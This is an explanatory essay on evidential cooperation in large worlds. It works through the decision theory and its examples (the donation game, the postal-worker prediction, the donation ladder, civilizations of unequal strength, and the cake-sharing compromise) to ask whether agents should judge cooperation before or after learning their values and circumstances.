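# Evidential cooperation in large worlds, judged before or after learning one's own values and circumstances

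## What evidential cooperation is, and the two standpoints from which it can be judged

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent has reason to promote the values of other agents whom it can never meet, influence or hear from, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting its own values. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. It combines two older ideas, that someone facing a person who reasons just as she does should treat her own choice as evidence about the other's, and that the universe is probably large enough to contain a great many agents who reason much as humans do. Oesterheld (2017) developed the idea at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). ECL has since replaced that name, according to the *Overview* of the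 Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that hosted some of the work.

An agent who accepts ECL in effect joins a bargain that nobody negotiated, and how she judges its terms depends on what she knows about herself. If she does not yet know whether her values are common or rare, or whether she will be powerful or weak, she may favour terms that she would reject once she found out. It is not obvious which of the two judgments she should act on.

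### Correlated choice in the donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. The players care only about their own bank balances, and the organiser says in the letter that they were picked because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

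If k of the other 19 players cooperate, a player gets 2k dollars by cooperating and 2k + 5 by defecting. Defecting is $5 better whatever k is, so it is the rational choice in ordinary game theory. But if all twenty defect, each gets only $5, when each could have had $38 if all had cooperated.

| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

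Now suppose that the other 19 are exact copies of the player, deciding in the same circumstances. They will all write the same letter as she does, so she will get $38 if she cooperates and $5 if she defects. She would still get $5 more by defecting while the others cooperated, but she cannot bring that about.

Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. He insisted that nothing about it was spooky, since no player's letter causes any other player's. Schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and all who reason correctly get the same one. In the same way, he thought, a player who reasons her way to C can expect anyone who reasons as she does to reach C too.

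Real agents are never exact copies, so whether a player should cooperate depends on how similar the others are to her. In the donation game, cooperating costs her $5 and each additional cooperator brings her $2, so she should cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators she should expect by more than 2.5. If the increase is spread evenly over 19 other players, choosing C has to raise her estimate of each one's chance of choosing C by about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth will often correlate as strongly as the thought experiments assume, and people usually have better evidence about one another than their own decisions.

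The general rule behind this reasoning is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. More exactly, an agent i with utility function uᵢ chooses the strategy αᵢ that maximizes

E[uᵢ(α₁, …, αₙ) | αᵢ],

which is the utility it should expect on the supposition that it chooses αᵢ. The other agents' strategies sit inside an expectation that is conditional on αᵢ, so whatever αᵢ indicates about them counts. Causal decision theory, the main rival, counts only what an act brings about, and in its standard form it favours defection even against copies. Oesterheld grants that most philosophers seem to endorse the causal theory. ECL does not need EDT in particular, because several newer theories also favour cooperating with a copy, but it does need the standard causal theory to be wrong.

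A common objection to EDT is that it treats every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose that a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects slightly against abscesses. Chewing is then evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it even though it can only help. Oesterheld replies that the correlation in the gum case comes from a gene that influences choices, whereas the players in the donation game correlate because they go through the same reasoning, and some decision theories count the second kind of correlation but not the first. He also doubts that EDT advises against chewing at all. If the gene works by making people crave gum, then a person who knows about the gene and decides by EDT learns little about her genes from her decision.

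### From twenty players to a large universe

Superrationality has few uses on Earth, so Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe with vastly more agents. The universe might be infinite in space, or it might contain many branches, as the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics implies. He supposes that the decisions of 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with one's own decision whether to cooperate. If a billion agents remain, and one's own cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, one should expect ten million more cooperators. Many free riders will also benefit, but their number does not affect the calculation.

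These agents also have to want different things, or there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere if she helps build a society full of happiness, art and science. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares mainly about art. Her world already contains most of the art she could want, but also a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. Both do better if each spends some effort on what the other values. They cannot make offers, check on each other or punish a cheat, so they are in the same position as Hofstadter's players. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes this as a collective prisoner's dilemma.

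In the simplest case, we can calculate when such an agent should help others. Suppose n agents are perfectly correlated, and each can produce either b_own for its own values or b_other for the values of each of k agents picked at random from the n. If all of them help, each agent has a probability of k/n of benefiting from any given act, so it should expect to gain n × (k/n) × b_other, or k × b_other, in total. Helping is therefore better whenever k × b_other exceeds b_own. With a single beneficiary, an agent should help a stranger's values whenever it can do more for them than for its own, giving its own no priority. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that all agents face the same choice, that they correlate perfectly, and that no agent's gain is another's loss.

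The argument for cooperating also depends on one's choice being correlated with the choices of agents who have different values. Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can reason alike, because a method of deciding is compatible with almost any values. But a large number of agents does not guarantee that this correlation is strong enough. One's choice is also evidence about agents who share one's values, and if it is mainly evidence about them, then deciding to cooperate is mostly evidence that they are giving their resources away. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents do correlate much more with those who share their values.

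An agent can gain from ECL only if it cares about the state of the world, not solely about its own conduct or experiences, and cares about regions it will never reach. A person who cares only about her own planet has nothing to gain, because no distant agent can do anything that she would value. Other agents must also be able to work out what she values and have some power to promote it, and the exchange must leave the parties better off than without it.

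Agents across a universe will have different resources and face different choices, so it is often unclear what it would even mean for them all to do the same thing. Oesterheld's solution is that they should all adopt the same goal. Each agent maximizes, in its own part of the universe, a compromise utility function

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

a weighted sum of the utility functions of everyone who cooperates. Treutlein shows why the sum has to be the same for everyone: if the cooperators maximize different sums, they miss outcomes that would be better for some of them and worse for none. An agent's gains from compromise are then the difference between the utility it should expect if everyone maximizes u* and the utility it should expect without any compromise. How to set the weights λ is a bargaining problem, and what seems a fair answer to it can change as the parties learn more about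 themselves.

### Precommitment and updatelessness

To precommit is to bind yourself to a policy before you learn something that would tempt you to abandon it. This can be useful even to people who reject EDT. Oesterheld imagines a follower of causal decision theory who does not care about copies of herself. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor common in decision theory examples, tells her that tonight it will make 19 copies of her, and that tomorrow the twenty of them will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual payoffs. Without a precommitment, she and her copies will all defect and get $5,000 each. But if tonight, before the copies exist, she can make herself into someone who will cooperate, she causes all twenty to cooperate and gets $38,000. She cannot influence agents in distant parts of the universe this way, because they are not made from her future self and nothing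 she does tonight will affect them.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduces a problem in which followers of EDT also have a use for precommitment. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now explains all this and truthfully tells you that the coin landed tails. Should you pay?

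Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Anyone who heard of the game in advance should commit to paying. Nesov rules out advance commitment by having Omega appear only after the coin has landed. The question is then whether to act as though one had made a commitment that one never had the chance to make.

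*Counterfactual mugging*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent who follows EDT and has learned how the coin landed will refuse to pay. Paying is evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin did not land heads. Under EDT, an agent counts what its choice indicates as well as what it causes, but this leaves open whether it should judge the choice by its current beliefs or its earlier ones.

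Using present beliefs is the updated standpoint. On the updateless standpoint, an agent judges a whole policy by the beliefs it held, or would have held, before it learned the facts in question, and then does what the policy prescribes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions and the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure in two steps. Before receiving any input, the agent computes for every possible mapping f the value

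EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It keeps the mapping f* with the highest value. When an observation X arrives, it performs f*(X) and has no need to calculate anything again. In Nesov's problem the mapping that pays on tails scores $4,950 and the mapping that refuses scores zero. On observing tails, then, the agent pays.

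An updateless agent still acts on what it observes. In Oesterheld's example, the best policy before biting into an apple is to throw it away if it tastes foul and keep eating if it tastes good, so an updateless agent who bites into a foul apple throws it away, as anyone else would. The two standpoints lead to different choices only when what an agent would do in one situation is relevant to how it fares in another. Omega's prediction connects tails and heads in this way. In ECL, the connection is correlation. For example, an agent's readiness to help when it is in the stronger position is evidence about how stronger agents act in situations where it is weak.

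### What the veil may hide

An agent that judges its policy from before it learned some fact is choosing behind a veil of ignorance, an imagined condition in which a chooser does not know certain things about itself. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made such veils famous in ethics. In ECL a veil might hide any of five things from the agent:

- what the other agents choose;
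- its position and its power, meaning whether anyone is placed to benefit it and whom it could benefit or exploit;
- the stakes, meaning which opportunities will come up and how much each value system could gain or lose by them;
- its own values;
- how common those values are among the agents with whom it correlates.

A veil can hide some of these facts and leave others in view. An agent may know its own values but not whether one in ten correlated agents shares them or nine in ten do. Learning one fact can also be evidence about another, which Treutlein models formally. In his model, each agent has a type, which covers both its values and its empirical situation, and all agents start with the same prior probabilities over types. Each agent then learns its own type and updates its beliefs about the others' types. In one of his examples, there are two types, each with a prior probability of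 one half, but an agent who knows its own type assigns only a one-quarter probability to any other agent being of the opposite type. Learning one's own values is some evidence that those values are widespread, much as drawing a red ball from an urn of unknown contents is some evidence that the urn holds many red balls. An agent in this example has to decide whether to base its part in the compromise on the prior probability of one half or the updated probability of one quarter.

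CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from 2017 or shortly after, brings the choice of standpoint down to a pizza.

Two brothers have to divide a pizza, and one of them is hungrier and likes pizza more. Half each is the ordinary fair division, and once the brothers know who is hungrier, the other has no selfish reason to accept less than half. If they had decided before either knew how hungry he would be, both would have had good reason to agree that the hungrier one gets more, since extra slices are worth more to each brother when he is hungry than when he is not. An updateless brother acts as if they had made that agreement, even though they never did. The post describes the case for doing so as intriguing, but expresses scepticism that humans should apply it to ECL.

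A cooperator in a large universe can be in the position of the less hungry brother in any of the five respects. She may learn that she is powerful, that the opportunities at hand mostly favour other people's values, or that most of the agents she correlates with already want what she wants. Should she then keep to the bargain she would have made before learning this, or act on the interests she now has? From the updated standpoint, she may still cooperate, but only as far as her cooperation is good news by her present values and beliefs. The updateless standpoint may require her to keep her side of a compromise that she now expects to leave her worse off.

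## How learning about others and about one's own position removes the reason to cooperate

In the donation game, a player treats her own choice as evidence about the other players because she has little other evidence about them. Better evidence can leave her with no reason to cooperate. Learning her own position can also remove that reason, if she finds that nobody can help her.

### Learning what the others will do

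Oesterheld illustrates the effect of better evidence with a story called the Devious postal worker. Twenty people play for the usual stakes ($2 to each of the others for cooperating, $5 to oneself for defecting), but they reply by post. One player writes C, for cooperate, on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and explains that the staff have watched these games for years, used to bet on the replies, and learned to predict them almost perfectly. They later began telling each player what the others would choose, and adjusted their methods until the predictions were nearly flawless again. Today they predict that 18 of her 19 fellow players will defect and one will cooperate. The worker hands back the card with a pen so that she can change her answer.

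Let N be the number of other players who cooperate. As in the original game, a player should cooperate only if doing so raises her expectation of N by more than 2.5. But once she has heard the prediction,

E[N | I cooperate, and the prediction is n defectors] ≈ E[N | I defect, and the prediction is n defectors].

She now learns almost nothing new about N from her choice. With one other cooperator, she gets $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting, so she should change her C to a D.

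Good news would have had the same effect. If the postal worker had said that all 19 others would cooperate, she would have expected $38 from cooperating and $43 from defecting. Every player hears such a prediction, and anyone who trusts it expects $5 more from defecting, whatever the prediction is. Among players who reason this way, only a prediction of widespread defection can come true.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect to remove her reason to cooperate. Suppose that it is right with probability r whichever card she sends, and that if it is wrong, all the others choose as she does. Cooperating then raises her expectation of N by 19(1 − r), which is more than 2.5 only if r is below about 87%. If she thinks the postal worker is 90% reliable, she should defect, even though she would have thought of the others as copies of herself if she had stayed at home.

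If only one player heard the prediction, she would profit from it, but when everyone hears one, almost everyone defects and they all end up poorer. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", refining a phrase of Paul Almond's. A player's choice is good evidence about the others only while she lacks better evidence.

If all twenty players had committed, before going to the post office, to cooperate whatever they heard there, the staff would have predicted that everyone would cooperate. Each player would then have received $38 instead of $5, even after giving up the extra $5 she could have gained by defecting at the last moment.

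The players must commit to cooperating even if they learn that the others will defect. If they had resolved to cooperate only on hearing that the others would, a prediction of universal defection would still have made all of them defect, and it would have come true. But a player who cooperates unconditionally can do worse when others don't share her policy. If 18 others defect, she gets $2 instead of $7, and each defector gets the $2 she sends. In that case, she has overestimated how closely the others' choices were tied to hers.

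Some information about other agents doesn't predictably remove the reason to cooperate. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes evidence that predictably leaves agents with very small estimated correlations from evidence that could move the estimate either way and doesn't change it on average. He argues that followers of EDT have reason to seek the second kind if it takes few resources to get and could change their minds about whether to cooperate.

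For example, suppose a player in the donation game thinks there is an even chance that her cooperation makes each of the others 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and an even chance that it makes no difference. On average, her cooperation adds 10 points, which is worth 19 × 0.1 × $2 = $3.80 to her. That is less than the $5 cost, so she wouldn't cooperate. If she could find out which is true, she would cooperate only in the first case, where she would gain $7.60 − $5 = $2.60. She has an even chance of being in that case, so finding out is worth about $1.30 to her in advance. She would be learning how similarly the others reason, whereas the postal worker tells her what they will choose.

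The same distinction may explain why learning a lot about a distant partner seems good in classic acausal trade but bad in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In classic acausal trade, learning about the partner seems useful because an agent usually wants to verify that the partner is cooperating. A LessWrong post on common confusions about ECL discusses this puzzle and tentatively suggests that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things.

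An agent who expects to receive harmful information may even pay to avoid it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the paper's version, the experimenters will tell her what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1.

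If she follows EDT and learns what is in the opaque box, she will take both boxes whatever it contains, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she can expect the opaque box to be empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and can expect a million dollars, so she pays the $1 to avoid learning. She would rather keep the dollar and commit herself to taking one box, but Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that she can't. A player in the donation game who can't commit herself has a similar reason to use a letterbox in the street rather than go to the post office.

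### Learning one's place on the ladder

In Oesterheld's donation ladder, unlike at the post office, the players are in different positions. Omega writes to a long list of people who make decisions in similar ways, and none of them knows their place on the list. Anyone who cooperates adds $5 to the next person's payoff, while anyone who defects adds $2 to their own. No other player can add to the first player's payoff, and the last player's choice affects nobody else.

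On a list of 100 people who are certain to choose alike, each player has a 99% chance of having someone above her. She should expect 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 if she cooperates and $2 if she defects. The person she helps can never help her, but someone else who faces the same choice probably can.

The players need not be certain to choose alike. For two similar agents who can each either give the other b_other or keep b_own, Oesterheld derives the condition

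b_other > b_own / [P(C | C) − P(C | D)],

where P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I do, and P(C | D) is the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and helping has to be worth at least five-thirds of what it costs. Applied to a long ladder, where cooperating moves $5 at a cost of $2, the condition requires a difference of more than 0.4. So players with an 80% match should cooperate.

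Now suppose Omega tells them all their places. No. 1 learns that nobody is above her. Her choice may still be excellent evidence about what the people below her will do, but none of them can send her anything, so she defects and takes $2. No. 2 can work out that the only person who could have helped him will defect, so he defects too. No. 3 can work out that No. 2 will defect, and the reasoning continues down the list until all 100 have defected and each has $2.

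No. 42 defects because he has reasoned down the list from No. 1, and so has made the postal worker's prediction for himself. His situation is almost identical to No. 41's, and without that reasoning he would have taken his own cooperation as a sign that No. 41 would cooperate. Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might do better not to reason this way. No. 1 will almost certainly notice that nobody is above her, but players with two-digit numbers might stop at the thought that the person above them will probably choose as they do, and go on cooperating. The same problem could arise in ECL, because although distant agents can't tell us what they have decided, we might work out enough about them to weaken the evidence our own choices give us about theirs.

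If the players choose a policy before learning their places, they can compare the payoffs at every place on the list:

| Policy, on a list of 100 | No. 1 | No. 2 | Nos. 3–99 | No. 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |
| Everyone cooperates | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| Everyone except No. 1 cooperates | $2 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.92 |
| Everyone except No. 100 cooperates | $0 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $4.97 |

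A player who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere on the list should judge each policy by its average payoff. She should excuse No. 100 from cooperating, because No. 100's sacrifice would help nobody, but not No. 1, who would gain $2 by defecting and cost No. 2 $5. The best policy therefore leaves No. 1 with nothing. She is the only player who does worse than if everyone had defected, in which case she would have had $2.

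Oesterheld also describes a donation tree, in which cooperating gives $2 to each of at least three people further down and defecting gives the player $5. Players who don't know their places can again expect more from cooperation, since three gifts of $2 are worth more than $5. If they learn their places, the player at the top has reason to defect, and then so do the players at each level below, as on the ladder.

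### A strong civilization meets a weak one

Power can put agents in the same position as players on a ladder, because the powerful can often help or harm the weak easily, while the weak can do little in return. Oesterheld imagines a universe of many civilizations that developed in similar ways but at different times. Most of them hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. You lead one of these civilizations and come across another that hasn't learned to harness the energy of its own star and still suffers from diseases you could cure in an instant. Your advisors want to destroy it and use its resources, and you have to decide whether to let them.

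Nothing the weaker civilization could do would repay you for sparing it. But you may be just as weak in the eyes of some civilization that you haven't met. If its leaders reason as you do, your decision to spare the weak is evidence that they would spare you. Let g be the value of the resources you could seize, L what you would lose if a stronger civilization destroyed you, q the probability that a stronger one finds you, and d the amount by which your own restraint raises the probability that it shows restraint. You should spare the weaker civilization if

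q × d × L > g.

You could lose everything you have but gain only what a primitive civilization owns, so L will probably be much larger than g. But that won't matter if q or d is close enough to zero.

The encounter teaches you a little about your position. If there are 1,000 civilizations and you are equally likely to hold any rank among them, you start with a 0.1% chance of being the strongest. Meeting one of the others at random and finding it weaker doubles that chance to 0.2%, so there is almost certainly still a civilization stronger than yours.

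If every civilization advertised its power, the strongest would know it was the strongest. For that civilization q would be zero, and unless its leaders were updateless or had precommitted themselves, they would have no reason of this kind to be gentle with anyone. The second strongest could then expect no mercy from the only civilization able to destroy it, so it would have no such reason either, and the same would follow for each weaker civilization in turn, as on the ladder. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide partly to prevent this. If one stays hidden, the others are more likely to do so too, and then none of them learns which is strongest.

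If civilizations adopt a policy of sparing the weak before any of them knows its rank, the policy protects all but the strongest. The strongest gives something up by sparing the others and gets no protection in return, while the weakest is protected and has no one to spare.

It is less clear that civilizations in such different positions would correlate at all. A decision to spare a particular planet has no obvious counterpart for a civilization that has never been able to threaten one. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden points out that it is easier to find a counterpart for a more abstract decision. For example, an agent might resolve to avoid actions that greatly harm the values of others with whom it plausibly correlates. Weak and strong civilizations can both make that resolution, and Finnveden thinks they can all gain if they all keep it. But the leaders of a civilization that knows it is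 the strongest can see that they would do better to make the resolution and then break it.

### Why should the first player cooperate?

No. 1 on the ladder gets $2 if she defects and nothing if she cooperates. Even if she were certain that all 99 players below would copy her, she would gain nothing, because their cooperation would only send money further down the list. Oesterheld accepts that once she knows her position, she "wins" by defecting, unless she has precommitted or is already updateless.

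No. 1 defects because nobody is in a position to help her, and no other player starts with that reason. No. 2 acquires a similar one only because she defects, and she loses nothing when he defects. This answers the objection that she is making an exception of herself. The objection does apply to Dennis, a player Oesterheld describes in the ordinary donation game, who would like the rational policy to be that everyone cooperates unless their name is Dennis. Another player, Dana, has exactly the same reason to make an exception for Dana, so if Dennis lets himself off, he should expect the others to do the same, and he loses as a result.

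An updateless agent has to grant all of this, but it can dispute that No. 1 should be choosing between $2 and nothing. On its view, she should judge the policy she is carrying out by what she could have expected from it before she knew her place. That was $4.95 if everyone cooperated, against $2 if everyone defected. She would gladly have bound herself to cooperate then, even knowing that she had a 1% chance of coming first and getting nothing. The $2 she now gives up is the cost of having had a 99% chance of $5, just as the $100 in counterfactual mugging is the cost of having had a chance of $10,000.

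This reply will satisfy No. 1 only if she already thinks that her earlier ignorance should govern what she does now. She can answer that she knows she won't receive $4.95 or anything else. Asking which kind of agent ends up richer doesn't help either. Among people at the top of a ladder, those who defect always have $2 more than those who cooperate, but averaged over all the places, a group of cooperators does much better than a group of defectors. We can't decide which comparison matters without already knowing whether No. 1 should take her place into account.

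The fixed policy is easier to defend at the post office than on a ladder, where someone always has to be first and is sacrificed for the others. If all twenty players keep to the policy at the post office, each gets $38 instead of $5.

### The Hirshleifer effect

People can be worse off for learning something too early. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagines a market in claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two states of the world. Some people start with more claims on one state, and some with more on the other. If someone announces the true state before trading opens, the people holding the right claims become richer, and the people holding the wrong ones can no longer trade them on the old terms. Since nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, Hirshleifer shows that a community of risk-averse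 people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, another's does the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to split whatever grows, each is sure of 50 bushels. If they hear a perfect forecast before they can agree, the farmer who is about to have a harvest has no selfish reason to share it, so each faces an even chance of 100 bushels or none. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of bushels she gets, this gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5, the same as a certain 25 bushels. She would therefore give up to 25 of her 50 bushels to prevent the forecast.

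The lucky farmer is in much the same position as No. 1. She wanted an agreement to share before the forecast, but she does better without one after it. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, call it the conventional view that better information about people's future incomes harms risk sharing, because it removes opportunities for insurance. Sharing doesn't add to the harvest, so the farmers gain from insurance only because they dislike risk. Cooperation on the ladder, by contrast, raises the average payoff from $2 to $4.95, so even players who don't mind risk would want it. The Devious postal worker is further from Hirshleifer's case, because its players learn about one another's choices and all hear the same sort of bad news.

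In Hirshleifer's model, the announcement does no harm if people have already traded to the position they want. A farmer who has signed a contract to share must hand over half her harvest whatever she later learns. Precommitment would bind No. 1 in the same way. An updateless No. 1 acts as if she had signed such a contract, but no court would enforce it if she changed her mind.

Early information can also be useful. Hirshleifer notes that if people can still change what they produce, they must weigh the benefit of investing in the right things against the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information*, a more recent economic analysis, likewise argues that public information makes it harder for people to insure one another but easier to protect themselves, so it is harmful only under certain conditions. Cooperators in a large universe also need some information about their position, since a civilization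 that doesn't know its own strength may not know whom it can help. On the ladder, No. 100 should act on the knowledge that she is last, because if she cooperates she gives up $2 and nobody receives anything.

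## How learning the stakes changes the terms of the compromise

A player who learns her place on the donation ladder can be left with no reason to cooperate. When players learn the stakes instead, often they can all still gain from cooperating, but terms that seemed fair before no longer do. In ECL, the weights in the compromise utility function u* set the terms, because they determine whose values take priority when the cooperators cannot serve everyone's.

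### Where the weights come from

Oesterheld derives the weighted sum from one modest requirement. Let P and Q be two lotteries over what all the agents do. If every agent likes P at least as much as Q, the compromise must rank P at least as high as Q. If the agents and the compromise also all maximize expected utility, then u* leads to the same choices as some weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, with no negative weights. This is a version of a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 with a flawed proof, which others later replaced.

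The theorem does not determine the weights, and even allows an agent to give all the weight to its own values. But an agent who favours its own values should expect the agents it correlates with to favour theirs, and they will all miss some worthwhile trades. Suppose that two agents each count their own utility one and a half times as heavily as the other's, and that each can either take 10 for itself or give the other 12. Each takes the 10, because it counts that as 15, though both would get 12 if both gave. Oesterheld therefore argues for weights that favour nobody. In 2017 he was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, and had no formal proof.

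Adding up everyone's utilities without weights is one way to try to be impartial, and Harsanyi defended it by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. But utility has no natural unit, so we have to choose a scale for each agent's utility function, and that choice determines how much weight she gets. If we multiply all of an agent's utilities by 100, she makes the same choices as before but counts for a hundred times as much in the sum.

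One common weighting is range normalization, which gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. This doesn't account for what each agent can contribute. Oesterheld imagines a compromise that gives equal weight to a millionaire and a beggar. The millionaire spends half her resources on what the beggar wants and gets little in return, so she would do better with no compromise. *Gains from trade*, an online post about bargaining between unequal parties, reports that range normalization had the most good properties of the weightings one project considered. But the post also objects that a much more powerful party would not accept it.

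Range normalization can also fail when the agents are equally powerful. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about a state of the world that is rarely attainable. Another divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect which kind she gets. An ordinary decision might change the first agent's normalized utility by 0.01 and the second's by 0.5. The compromise will then serve the second agent nearly all the time, and the first may have no reason to join it.

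Variance normalization deals with this case better. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation over a range of possible outcomes, so that all the functions have the same variance. If others can rarely do much for an agent, a chance to help it a great deal then counts for more. Oesterheld cites Owen Cotton-Barratt's result that, under certain assumptions, only variance normalization gives every party the same voting power.

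But an agent can have equal voting power and still end up worse off under the compromise. Suppose that agent A can give up 2 units of utility to give agent B 5. B could do something that would lower A's utility by 5 and its own by 2, but has no wish to. If we treat all four combinations of choices as equally likely, both agents' utilities have the same variance, so A and B get equal weights and A has to make the sacrifice. A gets nothing in return, because B wouldn't have harmed A anyway.

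### Equal gains, given what the agents know

Oesterheld prefers to choose the weights so that everyone expects the same gains from compromise, which makes it equally attractive to all parties. We still need a common unit to tell whether two gains are equal, but a mistake about the unit does less harm here than in an unweighted sum, because it may give an agent too small a gain but will not leave her worse off than without a compromise.

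Oesterheld leaves several details open. We might ask how much difference joining a compromise among all the others makes to an agent, rather than compare a full compromise with none. He also suggests gains should be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. Otherwise, an agent with very common values may have little reason to join, since others who share its values may already have secured the benefits.

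Sometimes no set of weights gives everyone a gain. In Oesterheld's Superrational cake cutting, three players own some cake and can send pieces to one another, but cannot communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. If we count each player's less preferred flavour as worth 1 per cake, their positions are:

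| | Owns at the start | Utility | After a good redistribution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

The redistribution benefits all three players, but maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities will not reliably produce it. Each flavour goes entirely to the player who gets the most weighted utility from it, so two flavours can go to at most two players unless there is a tie. With equal weights, player 2 gets all the strawberry cake, player 1 gets all the vanilla, and player 3 loses the cake she started with.

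This happens because the players' utilities rise in proportion to the amount of cake. If each extra slice were worth less than the last, a small change in the weights would move only a little cake between players. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist mainly when gains vary smoothly with the weights.

Even where suitable weights exist, they may stop being suitable as agents learn more, because the gains agents expect depend on what they know. Weights that divide the expected gains equally now may divide them very unequally once agents have new information.

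### The remote-controlled cake maker

Oesterheld shows this with two agents who will soon share control of a distant machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one, they know that the machine makes only one flavour, but not which. On day two, they will learn the flavour, and each will get two buttons and can press only one. One button sends one unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. The agents cannot communicate, but their reasoning about cooperation is perfectly correlated.

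If sᵢ and vᵢ are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake that agent i receives, the utility functions are

u₁ = 2s₁ + v₁ and u₂ = s₂ + 2v₂.

The agents are in symmetrical positions on day one, so they have good reason to settle on u* = u₁ + u₂. Suppose the machine then makes vanilla cake. Agent 1 can produce 1 unit of utility by keeping its cake or 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 by sending it, so it sends it. Agent 2 can produce 2 by keeping its cake or 1.2 by sending it, so it keeps it. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 units of cake, worth 4.4 to it, and agent 1 has none. With strawberry cake, the positions are reversed.

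If the agents instead choose their weights on day two, they already know that the flavour is vanilla. Agent 2 gets twice as much utility as agent 1 from any amount of vanilla cake, so u₂ has twice the standard deviation of u₁. Variance normalization therefore doubles the weight on u₁, and the compromise becomes u* = 2u₁ + u₂. A unit of cake now adds the same amount to u* whoever eats it, and each unit sent gives the other agent 1.2 units, so both agents send their cake. Each ends up with 1.2 units, compared with one unit without a compromise.

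To compare these arrangements from day one, we need a probability for each flavour. If we assume even odds for the sake of illustration, the utilities are:

| | Strawberry: agent 1 | Strawberry: agent 2 | Vanilla: agent 1 | Vanilla: agent 2 | Expected by each on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed on day one | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Weights reset on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
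| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

On day one, both agents prefer to fix the weights immediately, because the cake will then go to whoever likes it more. Each expects to gain 0.7 from this, but only 0.3 if they reset the weights on day two. Once they know that the flavour is vanilla, agent 1 can expect 1.2 from new weights, 1 from no compromise and nothing from the original weights.

Under the updateless compromise, agent 1 must therefore send its cake to agent 2, knowing that agent 2 will send nothing back. This would leave agent 1 worse off than if neither agent had thought of cooperating. It would be giving up its cake for the sake of what it would have gained if the machine had made strawberry cake.

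Unlike the first player on the ladder, agent 1 can still gain from cooperating after it learns its position. An agent who judges by its present information can ask for different terms instead of abandoning the compromise.

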